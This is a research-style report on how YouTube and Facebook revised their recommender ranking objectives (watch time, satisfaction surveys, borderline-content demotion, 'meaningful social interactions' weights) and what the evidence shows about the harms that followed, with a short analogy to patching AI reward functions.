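# Why revised ranking objectives created new harms, and what this implies for patching AI reward functions

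## What a ranking objective is and how one is revised

A recommender system is software that picks items such as posts, videos or products from a large stock and orders them for each person. Facebook's News Feed, the YouTube homepage and the "For You" feed on X all use one. The ranking objective is the quantity engineers built the recommender to maximise when it orders those items. On most large platforms, that quantity is based mainly on engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent.

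YouTube, Facebook and Twitter (now X) each replaced or adjusted its ranking objective after launch to fix a harm. Some of these changes worked as intended, and others caused new harms. OpenAI has had a similar problem with the scores it uses to train its chat models.

### How a feed is ordered

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a sequence of steps that the major platforms share. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules. A rough model that needs little computing power narrows the rest to a few hundred candidates. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on, and a formula combines those predictions into a single score. The system sorts the candidates by score, makes some final adjustments for variety and shows the top of the list. *How Does News Feed Predict What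 You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) reports that each Facebook user had more than a thousand candidate posts, that a lightweight model kept about 500 of them for full scoring, and that the whole process took place in the time the app took to open.

The formula is short:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The probability is the model's estimate of how likely this user is to take the action if the item appears. The weight sets how much that action adds to the score. X (2026) gives the same formula in the notes to its ranking code, with fifteen predicted actions. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights there, so a post the user would probably block ranks lower. Platforms also use demotions, which lower an item's score because a classifier or human rater has flagged it as harmful or low-quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement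 Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. Suppose two posts could be shown to a user, and a like always has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 5 |
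|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| An argument about a local election | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

With a comment worth two likes, the photo comes first. With a comment worth five, the argument does. The order flips once the comment weight passes 3.75, although both posts and all four predictions are exactly as they were. The formula also gives a furious comment the same credit as a kind one. (Facebook's 2018 formula valued some actions at many times a like, so the stakes there were larger than in this example.)

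Models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but no comparable record exists for learning the right weights. Some platforms set them by hand, and others let an algorithm search for the weights that most improve one overriding metric, such as how many users come back. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) proposes judging each behaviour by how faithfully it reflects value to the user, how hard it is for producers to manipulate, and how noisy the prediction of it is. How a behaviour scores on these criteria can change over time. Thorburn and colleagues point out that if designers make the like button bigger, more people press it and a like means less.

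### The score, the metric and the purpose

People use the word "objective" for three things. The first is the ranking score, which orders items in a fraction of a second. The second is the success metric, which a team uses to decide, over weeks or months, whether a change to the score was good. The third is the purpose that both are meant to serve. For example, YouTube tells creators that one goal of its recommendations is to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction".

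Engagement, such as clicks, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but hard to measure, such as long-term satisfaction. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that engagement is appealing because engineers have no good way to connect a decision about one post to its effect months later, whereas every post yields some engagement data immediately.

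Success metrics are also proxies, though they are measured over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predictions inside the formula from the metrics that teams check in a test of a week or two, the metrics they check over six to twelve months, and the company's headline figures, such as daily active users. Any of these measures can improve without improving what it stands for. For example, a higher comment weight can produce more comments without adding daily users, and it can add daily users without making anyone more satisfied.

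Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later workshop with 15 platforms, gives an example. A team might find that engagement on day 7 of past experiments predicted engagement on day 60. If the team then sends users a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement rises but no longer predicts day-60 engagement in the same way.

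Testing will reveal a mistake in the score if the metric is sound, but if the metric has the same fault, the change will pass the test.

### From proposal to launch, and after

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Instagram revises its ranking objective. Someone proposes a new term or a different weight. Because the scoring formula is not itself a trained model, engineers can make the change through configuration, ship it in hours and reverse it just as fast. They first run an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Reviewers then look at the success metrics and at the guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen if it is to launch.

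Launch decisions still involve trade-offs. One term in Instagram's ranking objective predicts whether a user will ask for more posts like a recommended one. Instagram launched it for a 0.63% improvement in a measure of interest in posts from accounts the user does not follow, although it reduced the time people spent in the feed by 0.118%.

Engineers keep adjusting the formula after a launch, and each new weight changes the effect of the others. Instagram launched another term that was estimated to raise sessions, roughly the number of separate visits, by 0.066%. Eight weeks later, after engineers had retuned the formula around it, a new experiment estimated the gain at 0.009%, too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the retuning. They also note that launch estimates tend to be too high, because teams launch the changes that happened to look best.

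A platform can catch slow effects by keeping a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for a long time. Facebook did something close to this when it removed some quality terms, including the ones against clickbait, from the formula for a random group of users. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others after one month but were less active after two years. A team with only the first month's data would have had a reason to remove the quality terms.

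Reversals like that seem to be uncommon. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider them a prevalent concern, and in 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. But the participants named changes to content quality signals as one of the exceptions, and platforms trying to repair a harm very often change those signals.

### What a short test leaves out

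A typical test lasts between three days and three months, by the workshop's estimate. Longer tests would help with slow changes in user behaviour, but not much with two other problems.

The first is that producers change what they make. In the invented example, suppose a page owner learns that ending each post with a provocative question raises the chance of a comment by 0.04. This adds 0.20 to the score under the new weights, two and a half times the 0.08 it added under the old ones. The page owner has little reason to notice the difference during the test. Each arm of the Instagram experiments took 3% of traffic, and in a test of that size nearly all of a creator's audience is still on the old formula. Most adaptation therefore comes after launch. By then, even a holdout group kept on the old formula is a poor comparison, because its members also see the new kind of post.

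Engineers can try to experiment on producers directly, but each viewer sees only one list, so the engineers have to blend posts ranked by two different models into it. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) addresses this problem. Cunningham and colleagues add that the platforms' long-running comparisons with chronological feeds, some lasting years, measured only effects on viewers.

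The other problem is that users affect one another. A person in the test group who comments more also changes what friends in the control group see. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a less obvious way this happens, through training data. In one field experiment, users in the test group received more recently published content, and the algorithms for both groups learned from a shared pool of data that included those users' reactions. The two groups grew more alike than they would have been in isolation, or at least could no longer be cleanly compared.

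Assigning whole countries or clusters of connected users to one version reduces this leakage, but it also reduces statistical power. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) notes that cluster designs get weaker as the connections between producers and consumers get denser. Some harms would not show up in any such comparison. Narayanan argues that if a ranking change damages a country's politics, it damages the control group's country as well, so the two groups will look the same however long the test runs.

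### The likeness to a reward function

When developers train an AI model by reinforcement, a reward function gives each of the model's outputs a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher. This closely resembles ranking, where engineers also choose a number to stand in for what they want, often a weighted sum, and use an optimiser to raise it. In both cases, engineers are tempted to respond to trouble with a patch, a local change intended to remove one observed fault and leave the rest alone. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot makers may have the same difficulty predicting long-run effects when they tweak a language model or its standing instructions. However, a recommender selects among posts that people have already made, and it influences what creators make next slowly, through their audience figures. Training directly changes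 the model that produces the outputs, so the model adapts as creators do, but within the training run itself.

### Four verdicts and four kinds of evidence

When a platform revises its objective to repair a harm, the result can be any of these:

- The revision worked. The harm fell and stayed down for as long as anyone measured it, and no comparable harm grew in its place.
- It failed on its own target. The harm stayed where it was or got worse.
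- It moved the harm elsewhere. The targeted harm fell while another grew, perhaps among different people or in a different kind of content.
- It worked at first and drifted. The early gain faded or reversed as producers, users or the rest of the formula changed.

This report judges each revision against the harm the platform set out to repair. "Worked" is the hardest verdict to support, because it requires that someone looked for damage elsewhere and over a long enough time.

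Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that temporarily raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who got the boosted clips, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the increase to anything but the campaign, which plainly failed to reduce late-night use. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from the responses that these users liked celebrity videos. They support this with data on what the users saw afterwards, but random assignment does not establish this explanation as firmly as it establishes the effect.

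A comparison over time uses figures from before and after the revision. It covers everyone, including producers, but the figures may also reflect the many other changes a platform makes in the same months, as well as changes in the outside world. A sharp break in the week of a launch is therefore much better evidence of the revision's effect than a slow trend.

Leaked internal memos usually rank third as evidence. They can show what employees believed and when, but that doesn't establish that the employees were right. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking had devalued friendship on the site; colleagues disagreed in the comments. Some memos, however, report randomised experiments that the company never published. The one-month figure from Facebook's test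 of fewer quality terms comes from such a document, and it deserves slightly less weight than a published experiment because outsiders cannot check the method.

Company statements are good evidence of what a platform changed and the reason it gave, but weaker evidence of the effects, because the company chooses which figures to release. YouTube has written that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Cunningham and colleagues cite another account from inside YouTube, apparently of the same change, in which watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and then recovered. Both can be true, but only the second shows that a three-week test would have counted against the change.

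## YouTube's change from counting views to counting watch time

In March 2012, YouTube changed its ranking objective for search results and suggested videos from views to watch time. It wanted to stop rewarding videos that tricked people into clicking.

Cristos Goodrow, who had taken over search and recommendations a year earlier, described the problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). The team had trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and view counts rose sharply. But a person looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try one video after another, and each click counted as a success even though the video had disappointed them.

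In a blog post for creators that year, YouTube wrote that longer viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and that it also meant more revenue for YouTube's partners. Under the new objective, YouTube tried to suggest whichever video would add the most watch time to the whole viewing session, including time spent on any videos the person watched afterwards.

Views fell by about 20% on the day of the launch, so the drop is hard to attribute to anything else. Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people kept visiting and that watch time rose significantly. Average watch time also reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year before, but other changes during that year may have contributed.

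Some creators lost much of their income. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make these videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. YouTube had also heard from creators who made their videos longer to collect more minutes, and from others who made them shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share. It told both groups that the tactic might not help, because the length of the session was what counted. YouTube gave no figures for how common either tactic was, so these accounts are evidence that some creators tried to game the new objective, but not that videos in general got longer.

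### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, YouTube's leaders set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which draws on John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, reports that YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. In November 2017, a Reuters story carried by Arab News reported that recommendations drove 70% of watch time, up from 40% in early 2014.

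This goal made watch time both the company's main success metric and the quantity its recommender maximised. A false video that held people's attention would rank well, and the result would count as an improvement in a test based on watch time.

Bloomberg News spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees for a 2019 investigation, which the Daily Herald ran as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. It reported that staff had repeatedly raised concerns about false and inflammatory videos that stayed just within the rules. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, suggested before leaving in 2016 that YouTube keep such videos on the site but stop recommending them, and YouTube rejected the idea. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else and said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems.

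In October 2017, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, proposed applying the same logic to creators' pay, which would depend on how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if no ads ran. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan. Two people told Bloomberg that he feared it would feed viewers even more of what they already believed, while a third said the worry was that it would make payments too complicated.

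### From minutes to satisfaction

By then YouTube had already started to revise watch time itself. Jim McFadden, one of its engineers, told Reuters that he had watched a commencement speech by David Foster Wallace and thought it was really good, but that nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he liked it. He worried that many people felt their evenings of sports highlights and make-up tutorials were a waste. (Facebook had a similar worry about passive video, which it acted on in 2018.)

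YouTube responded by surveying viewers. According to Arab News, it introduced the new satisfaction measure in January 2017, based on a survey of nearly 10% of users. One version asked people to rate a recently watched video on a five-step scale, from among the best they had seen to among the worst. In 2021, YouTube described a rating from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos that the viewer rates four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime".

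Most viewings never get a survey rating, so YouTube uses the ratings it does collect to train a model that estimates how any viewer would rate a video. The ranking can use this estimate much as it uses a predicted click. Used this way, surveys are part of the objective, but a platform can also use them only to check its metrics.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the system predicts the following for one viewer.

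| Video | Predicted minutes watched | Chance of four or five stars | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compilation of celebrity mishaps | 20 | 0.30 | 6 |
| A language lesson | 12 | 0.75 | 9 |

Watch time puts the compilation first, and valued watch time puts the lesson first. (YouTube says its system follows no set formula, so the real calculation is surely messier.)

To test the model, YouTube holds back some survey answers from training and compares them with the predictions. But this only tests the model on people who answer surveys. If people who ignore surveys have different tastes, the predictions for them could be wrong without the test showing it.

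A bigger problem is that people can be satisfied with falsehoods. If someone rated a moon-hoax video among the best of the week, the system would recommend it more widely. Goodrow acknowledged this to Reuters in 2017, saying that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

A related weakness is that loyal fans tend to give their favourite channels glowing ratings, according to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, found more than 30 likes for every dislike on the latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Viewers can also gang up on a video, as when they mass-disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 in protest at its policies.

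Bergen and Shaw also reported two new internal metrics: the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments, and "quality watch time", which YouTube hoped would identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. The company had not yet decided how to define quality watch time, although people familiar with the plans said both metrics already influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay. Bloomberg's investigation in the Daily Herald also mentions a "responsibility" metric, which YouTube said it had used for recommendations since 2017 and which included the satisfaction surveys. YouTube declined to describe it fully, so outsiders cannot tell how much these metrics changed the ranking.

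### Demoting borderline content

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting miracle cures or a flat earth. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the site's content. Kelleher (2019) notes in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed article on how recommendations led viewers to such material. The policy was close to the one Zunger had proposed.

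The new demotion was a different kind of repair because it overrides what viewers value, whereas the surveys were an attempt to measure that more accurately. YouTube explains that it doesn't want to recommend flat-earth videos, even though some viewers may be very satisfied with them.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes how outside evaluators judge videos using public guidelines. Each video receives up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube then trains a model to reproduce the evaluators' judgements and uses it on far more videos than people could review.

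YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported in June 2019 that the watch time such videos got from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. By December, YouTube had made more than 30 changes and put the fall at 70%. The 70% figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January, and it covers only recommendations for channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. YouTube had extended the policy worldwide by March 2021.

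These figures leave out viewing by subscribers and viewing that came from searches or links on other sites. YouTube also decides what counts as borderline, and it doesn't say whether it used the same classifier to demote the videos and to measure the result. If it did, a borderline video that the classifier missed would still be recommended and wouldn't be counted in the statistics.

There is one good outside check. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected recommendations every day from October 2018 to February 2020. They started from the latest videos of more than 1,000 news and information channels, without logging in, and gathered over 8 million recommendations. A text classifier then estimated how many led to conspiracy videos. (When the researchers checked it by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged really were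 conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of those that were.)

The share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell to about 3% by early June 2019, which broadly supports YouTube's claim. However, both the study and YouTube's own figures measure the fall from around the peak, so some of it might have happened anyway.

Some of the improvement also faded. Faddoul and colleagues found that, with more weight given to recommendations beside popular videos, the conspiracy share rose again after May 2019 and ended up only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement. The share of conspiracy recommendations from ten channels fell from over 20% to below 0.5%, while the share from five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Most of the rising channels mixed conspiracies with legitimate videos. The researchers could not determine the cause from their data, but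 they suggest that creators may have learned to get around the policy, that YouTube may have been automating what had been manual review, or that it may have relaxed its criteria.

YouTube's two goals for its recommender are now to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. The signals YouTube lists include which videos people choose, ignore or dismiss, how long they watch, and their likes, comments and survey answers. So watch time is still part of the objective, but YouTube no longer presents it as the goal. Search Engine Journal quotes YouTube's Todd Beaupré describing the focus on satisfaction as an attempt to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do.

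### Did watch time promote extreme videos?

The best-known charge is that the recommender led ordinary viewers towards extremism one video at a time. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign, YouTube autoplayed white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations before leaving Google in 2013 and later co-wrote the conspiracy study, became a prominent critic and told Reuters that "users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth."

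Bloomberg's sources also said that in early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that it ranked alongside music, sports and gaming in engagement. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall the exercise.

Browsing data make this last story look doubtful, at least if engagement means time. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used desktop records from 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019. In 2019, far-right channels accounted for 0.30% of watch time and "anti-woke" channels, which mainly oppose progressive movements, for 1.02%. The result might differ if engagement were measured in comments, because a small but vocal audience would then look much bigger. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*,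 found that alt-right channels had nearly one comment for every five views in 2018.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people who commented on milder channels, such as those of the "intellectual dark web", were more likely to comment on alt-right ones later. This is consistent with gradual radicalisation, but the same pattern would appear if those people were already moving towards the alt-right and would have found the videos without the recommender.

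Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked directly for the escalation and found no trend towards more extreme videos within a viewing session. People who watched far-right videos on YouTube also sought out far-right material elsewhere online. Yet the far right's share of watch time had nearly doubled since 2016 while its audience shrank slightly, so a small group was apparently watching more. The study is especially valuable because most of its data come from before the 2019 repair. Its main weakness is that it recorded what people watched but not what YouTube offered them.

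By contrast, *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found that 14 of the 23 early studies it examined implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic content, while 7 had mixed results and 2 did not implicate it. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a study may show that recommendations can lead to extreme videos without showing how many people follow them.

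Later studies measured this better, but mostly after YouTube had repaired the system. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube, and what it recommended to them, in the second half of 2020. Among people who did not subscribe to any alternative or extremist channel, only 3% watched a video from one because of a recommendation. Most viewing of these channels came from a small group with high levels of racial or gender resentment, who often subscribed to them or followed links from other sites. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound and note that YouTube may have radicalised the people most at risk before 2019.

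*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own taste. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then continued with that person's choices, while the other three followed recommendations. Across 125 histories from 2021 and 2022, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than those that followed the person's choices, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of far-right content.

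Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) reached a less reassuring result in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, which used 100,000 automated accounts. Recommendations did not become meaningfully more ideologically extreme as the accounts followed more of them, but a growing proportion came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a recommender can be milder than a committed partisan's own choices and still show people more bad material than it should.

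It is still unclear whether YouTube's recommendations change viewers' political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 8,883 people used an imitation of YouTube built by the researchers. In three of the experiments, some participants got recommendations that mostly matched the slant of the last video, and others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. They were deliberately more slanted than YouTube's own, so the result has some bearing on older versions of the system. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from years of viewing or on a few vulnerable people.

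In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 12,000 automated sessions from the 2022 French presidential campaign. The accounts had no viewing history, yet nearly all the politicians' videos that YouTube recommended came from the far left or far right. This imbalance was there from the first step and grew only slightly afterwards, so a test for escalation alone would miss most of it. However, the study can't determine how much of the imbalance came from the recommender and how much from the supply of videos, and the most recommended sources included only two centrist political channels.

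None of these studies compares ranking by watch time with the earlier ranking by views. Their oldest browsing data begin in 2016, almost four years after the change. A system that maximised clicks might have promoted outrage and conspiracies just as much. YouTube could have tested this in 2012, but its accounts of the change give figures only for views, visits and viewing time.

Audits of recommendations also provide little evidence about what the objective encouraged creators to make. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, combined viewing histories with surveys of Americans in 2021 and 2022. They compared 52 people whose views became markedly more extreme with 286 whose views stayed stable. The channels that the first group favoured used much angrier language, and changes in what channels produced generally came before changes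 in what people watched. This suggests that creators were an important influence, but among the people who became more extreme, the anger in what they watched also affected the anger in what channels made. The first group is small, and data from 2021 and 2022 cannot show whether the 2012 change encouraged any of this.

### Clickbait and extreme content

The 2012 change was effective against its main target, clickbait videos that people opened and quickly abandoned. Views fell suddenly but the number of visitors did not, which is good evidence that YouTube had stopped rewarding these videos. But YouTube gave no count of misleading videos before and after the change, and it credits part of the improvement to the satisfaction measures it added later. Watch time also gave full credit for hours that people regretted, and YouTube needed the surveys to correct this.

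YouTube was recommending a lot of conspiracy videos by late 2018, but no study shows that the 2012 change to watch time was the cause, or that the recommender radicalised large numbers of ordinary viewers. YouTube reduced these recommendations by demoting the videos in 2019, but part of that reduction had been reversed by early 2020.

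## Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

While YouTube turned to satisfaction surveys, Facebook addressed its worry about passive video by rewarding posts that got people to interact with one another. In January 2018, it announced that the News Feed would show more posts from friends, family and groups and fewer from publishers and brands. It began ranking posts by meaningful social interactions (MSI), a point system that scored interactions by type and by how close the people were.

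Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked in 2021. The fullest accounts are two news articles from that year, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, The Wall Street Journal) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN).

### Two reasons for the change

Facebook publicly presented the change as a way to improve people's well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research showing that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with others. The New York Times' *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018) reported that he wanted less "passive content", meaning videos and articles that require little of the viewer, so that people's time on the site was well spent. He warned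 that people would probably spend less time on the site. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions.

A month earlier, two Facebook researchers had summarised the research in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were greater when people talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates alone was not enough. In another study, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

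So the research linked conversations between people who know each other well to benefits. It gave no reason to think that a comment under a news story or a politician's post would do anyone good.

Facebook also had a commercial reason, which it publicised much less. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they concluded that video and other professional content was probably partly responsible. In a training video, an employee gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

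Facebook had both a commercial reason and a well-being reason to want less video and more conversation, so it could reasonably hope that one change would serve both. But any comment would help with the commercial problem, while a comment's effect on someone's well-being depends on who wrote it and what it says.

### How Facebook set the weights

Facebook adopted the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a working formula by the end of the year. Metz quotes an internal note of 21 December in which the team asked how it could use "rigorous research and science" to choose the weights "in a little over one month".

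The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends.

The team also analysed experiments that slightly increased the number of likes on some posts and comments on others. It used the results to predict how many extra original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. This measure is much more directly relevant to the decline in posting than to well-being, because a person might post more after either kind or provoking feedback, and the number of new posts wouldn't show which it was.

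The team settled on this scale for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the closeness of the relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (The two articles disagree about events. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.)

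Facebook set part of the scale before the 2018 change. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that the company had counted emoji reactions five times as much as likes since 2017.

Facebook used MSI both to measure success and to rank posts. The success metric added up points for interactions that had taken place. For ranking, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook used the usual weighted sum of predicted actions, adjusted for closeness. The ranking also accounted for downstream MSI, a prediction of the comments and shares a post would gather further along a chain of reshares.

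The score and the metric therefore had the same faults, as they did when YouTube optimized for watch time. If the new ranking produced a thousand extra angry comments between friends, the metric could rise by as much as 30,000 points, which would count as success.

The closeness multiplier was the part of the formula that most directly reflected the change's publicly stated purpose. Narayanan points out that a system built to predict engagement should learn without a multiplier whether a user engages more with friends or with brands. He interprets the multiplier as a deliberate preference for friends and family, even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement.

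But the closeness multiplier had less effect than the weights for interaction types. If the multiplier for friends was 1, closeness could change an interaction's value by a factor of just over three, while its type could change it by a factor of 30. A significant comment from a stranger was worth nine points, as much as nine likes from friends. Comments are rarer than likes, which justifies some of the difference, but the rest is hard to reconcile with a survey in which people cared more about who interacted than how they did so.

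The weight for reshares is also puzzling, because many people surveyed did not much value reshares of their posts. A plain reshare was worth only 5 points, but one with a few words of text was worth as much as a comment. Narayanan suggests that Facebook chose these weights to identify posts that might go viral and spread them further.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that significant internal and external research had gone into MSI, and that the company had tested three strengths of the scale on a subset of users before launch. But Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society noted that the document mentions no survey about the content of people's posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said that a switch like this would need "thousands of different ways of testing it".

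### A worked example

Suppose a friend announces in Post A that she has passed her nursing exams, and Post B blames cyclists for a town's traffic jams. All the interactions with Post A come from friends. The table shows, with invented figures, what Post B would score if its interactions came from friends, fellow group members or strangers.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 20 |
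| Angry reactions | 0 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 30 |
| Score between friends | 320 | 970 |
| Score within a group | – | 485 |
| Score between strangers | – | 291 |

Post A has 204 interactions and Post B has 60, but between friends Post B scores three times as much. It also wins if the argument takes place within a group. Post A comes out ahead only if the people arguing about cyclists are strangers, and four more comments would put Post B in front even then. (When ranking, Facebook used predicted interactions in place of these counts, but the weights have the same effect.)

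The scores would be the same whatever the 30 comments said. "So proud of you, Anna" and "You people make me sick" both have five words, so each is worth 30 points. A sister's "Congratulations!" is too short to count as significant. On the reported scale, 30 comments earn the same points whether they come from 30 neighbours discussing a new cycle lane or from two people trading insults. Post B loses no points if someone else reads the insults, feels worse and closes the app.

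Reactions are ambiguous too. In 2019, a Facebook employee pointed out that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet the formula still gave all reactions the same weight. (Facebook later reduced the weight of angry reactions, and eventually set it to zero.)

For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. A long comment from a close friend is probably more likely to have such an impact than a stranger's like, but Facebook's formula did not measure the impact itself.

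### Use of Facebook after the change

By Facebook's commercial measures, the change worked for a while. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that called the use of MSI throughout 2018 "beneficial for most metrics", including likes and comments between users, daily use and revenue.

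The evidence on whether the change achieved its public purpose is more mixed. One memo noted that content shared by close connections was more trustworthy, and that users found it more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Neither article gives the percentage, or mentions any comparison of people's well-being before and after the change. Facebook could have asked users about loneliness and mood, since it had justified the change by its effect on both.

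The two articles also seem to disagree about time spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that increased. Both could be right, because the News Feed is only part of Facebook. Total time could fall while time in the feed rose if people watched fewer videos elsewhere on the site and spent longer reading comments in the feed.

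The dates also differ. The Journal cites tests from August 2018, while CNN's source looked back over the whole year. By the end of September, Facebook was using more video in some countries, which may have increased viewing. Neither article gives figures for time spent, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Facebook had already reduced the time people spent on the site before it launched MSI, through changes that included showing fewer viral videos, so this reduction should not be mistaken for an effect of MSI. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) put the reduction at roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes per daily user. WGBH (2018) put it at roughly 5%.

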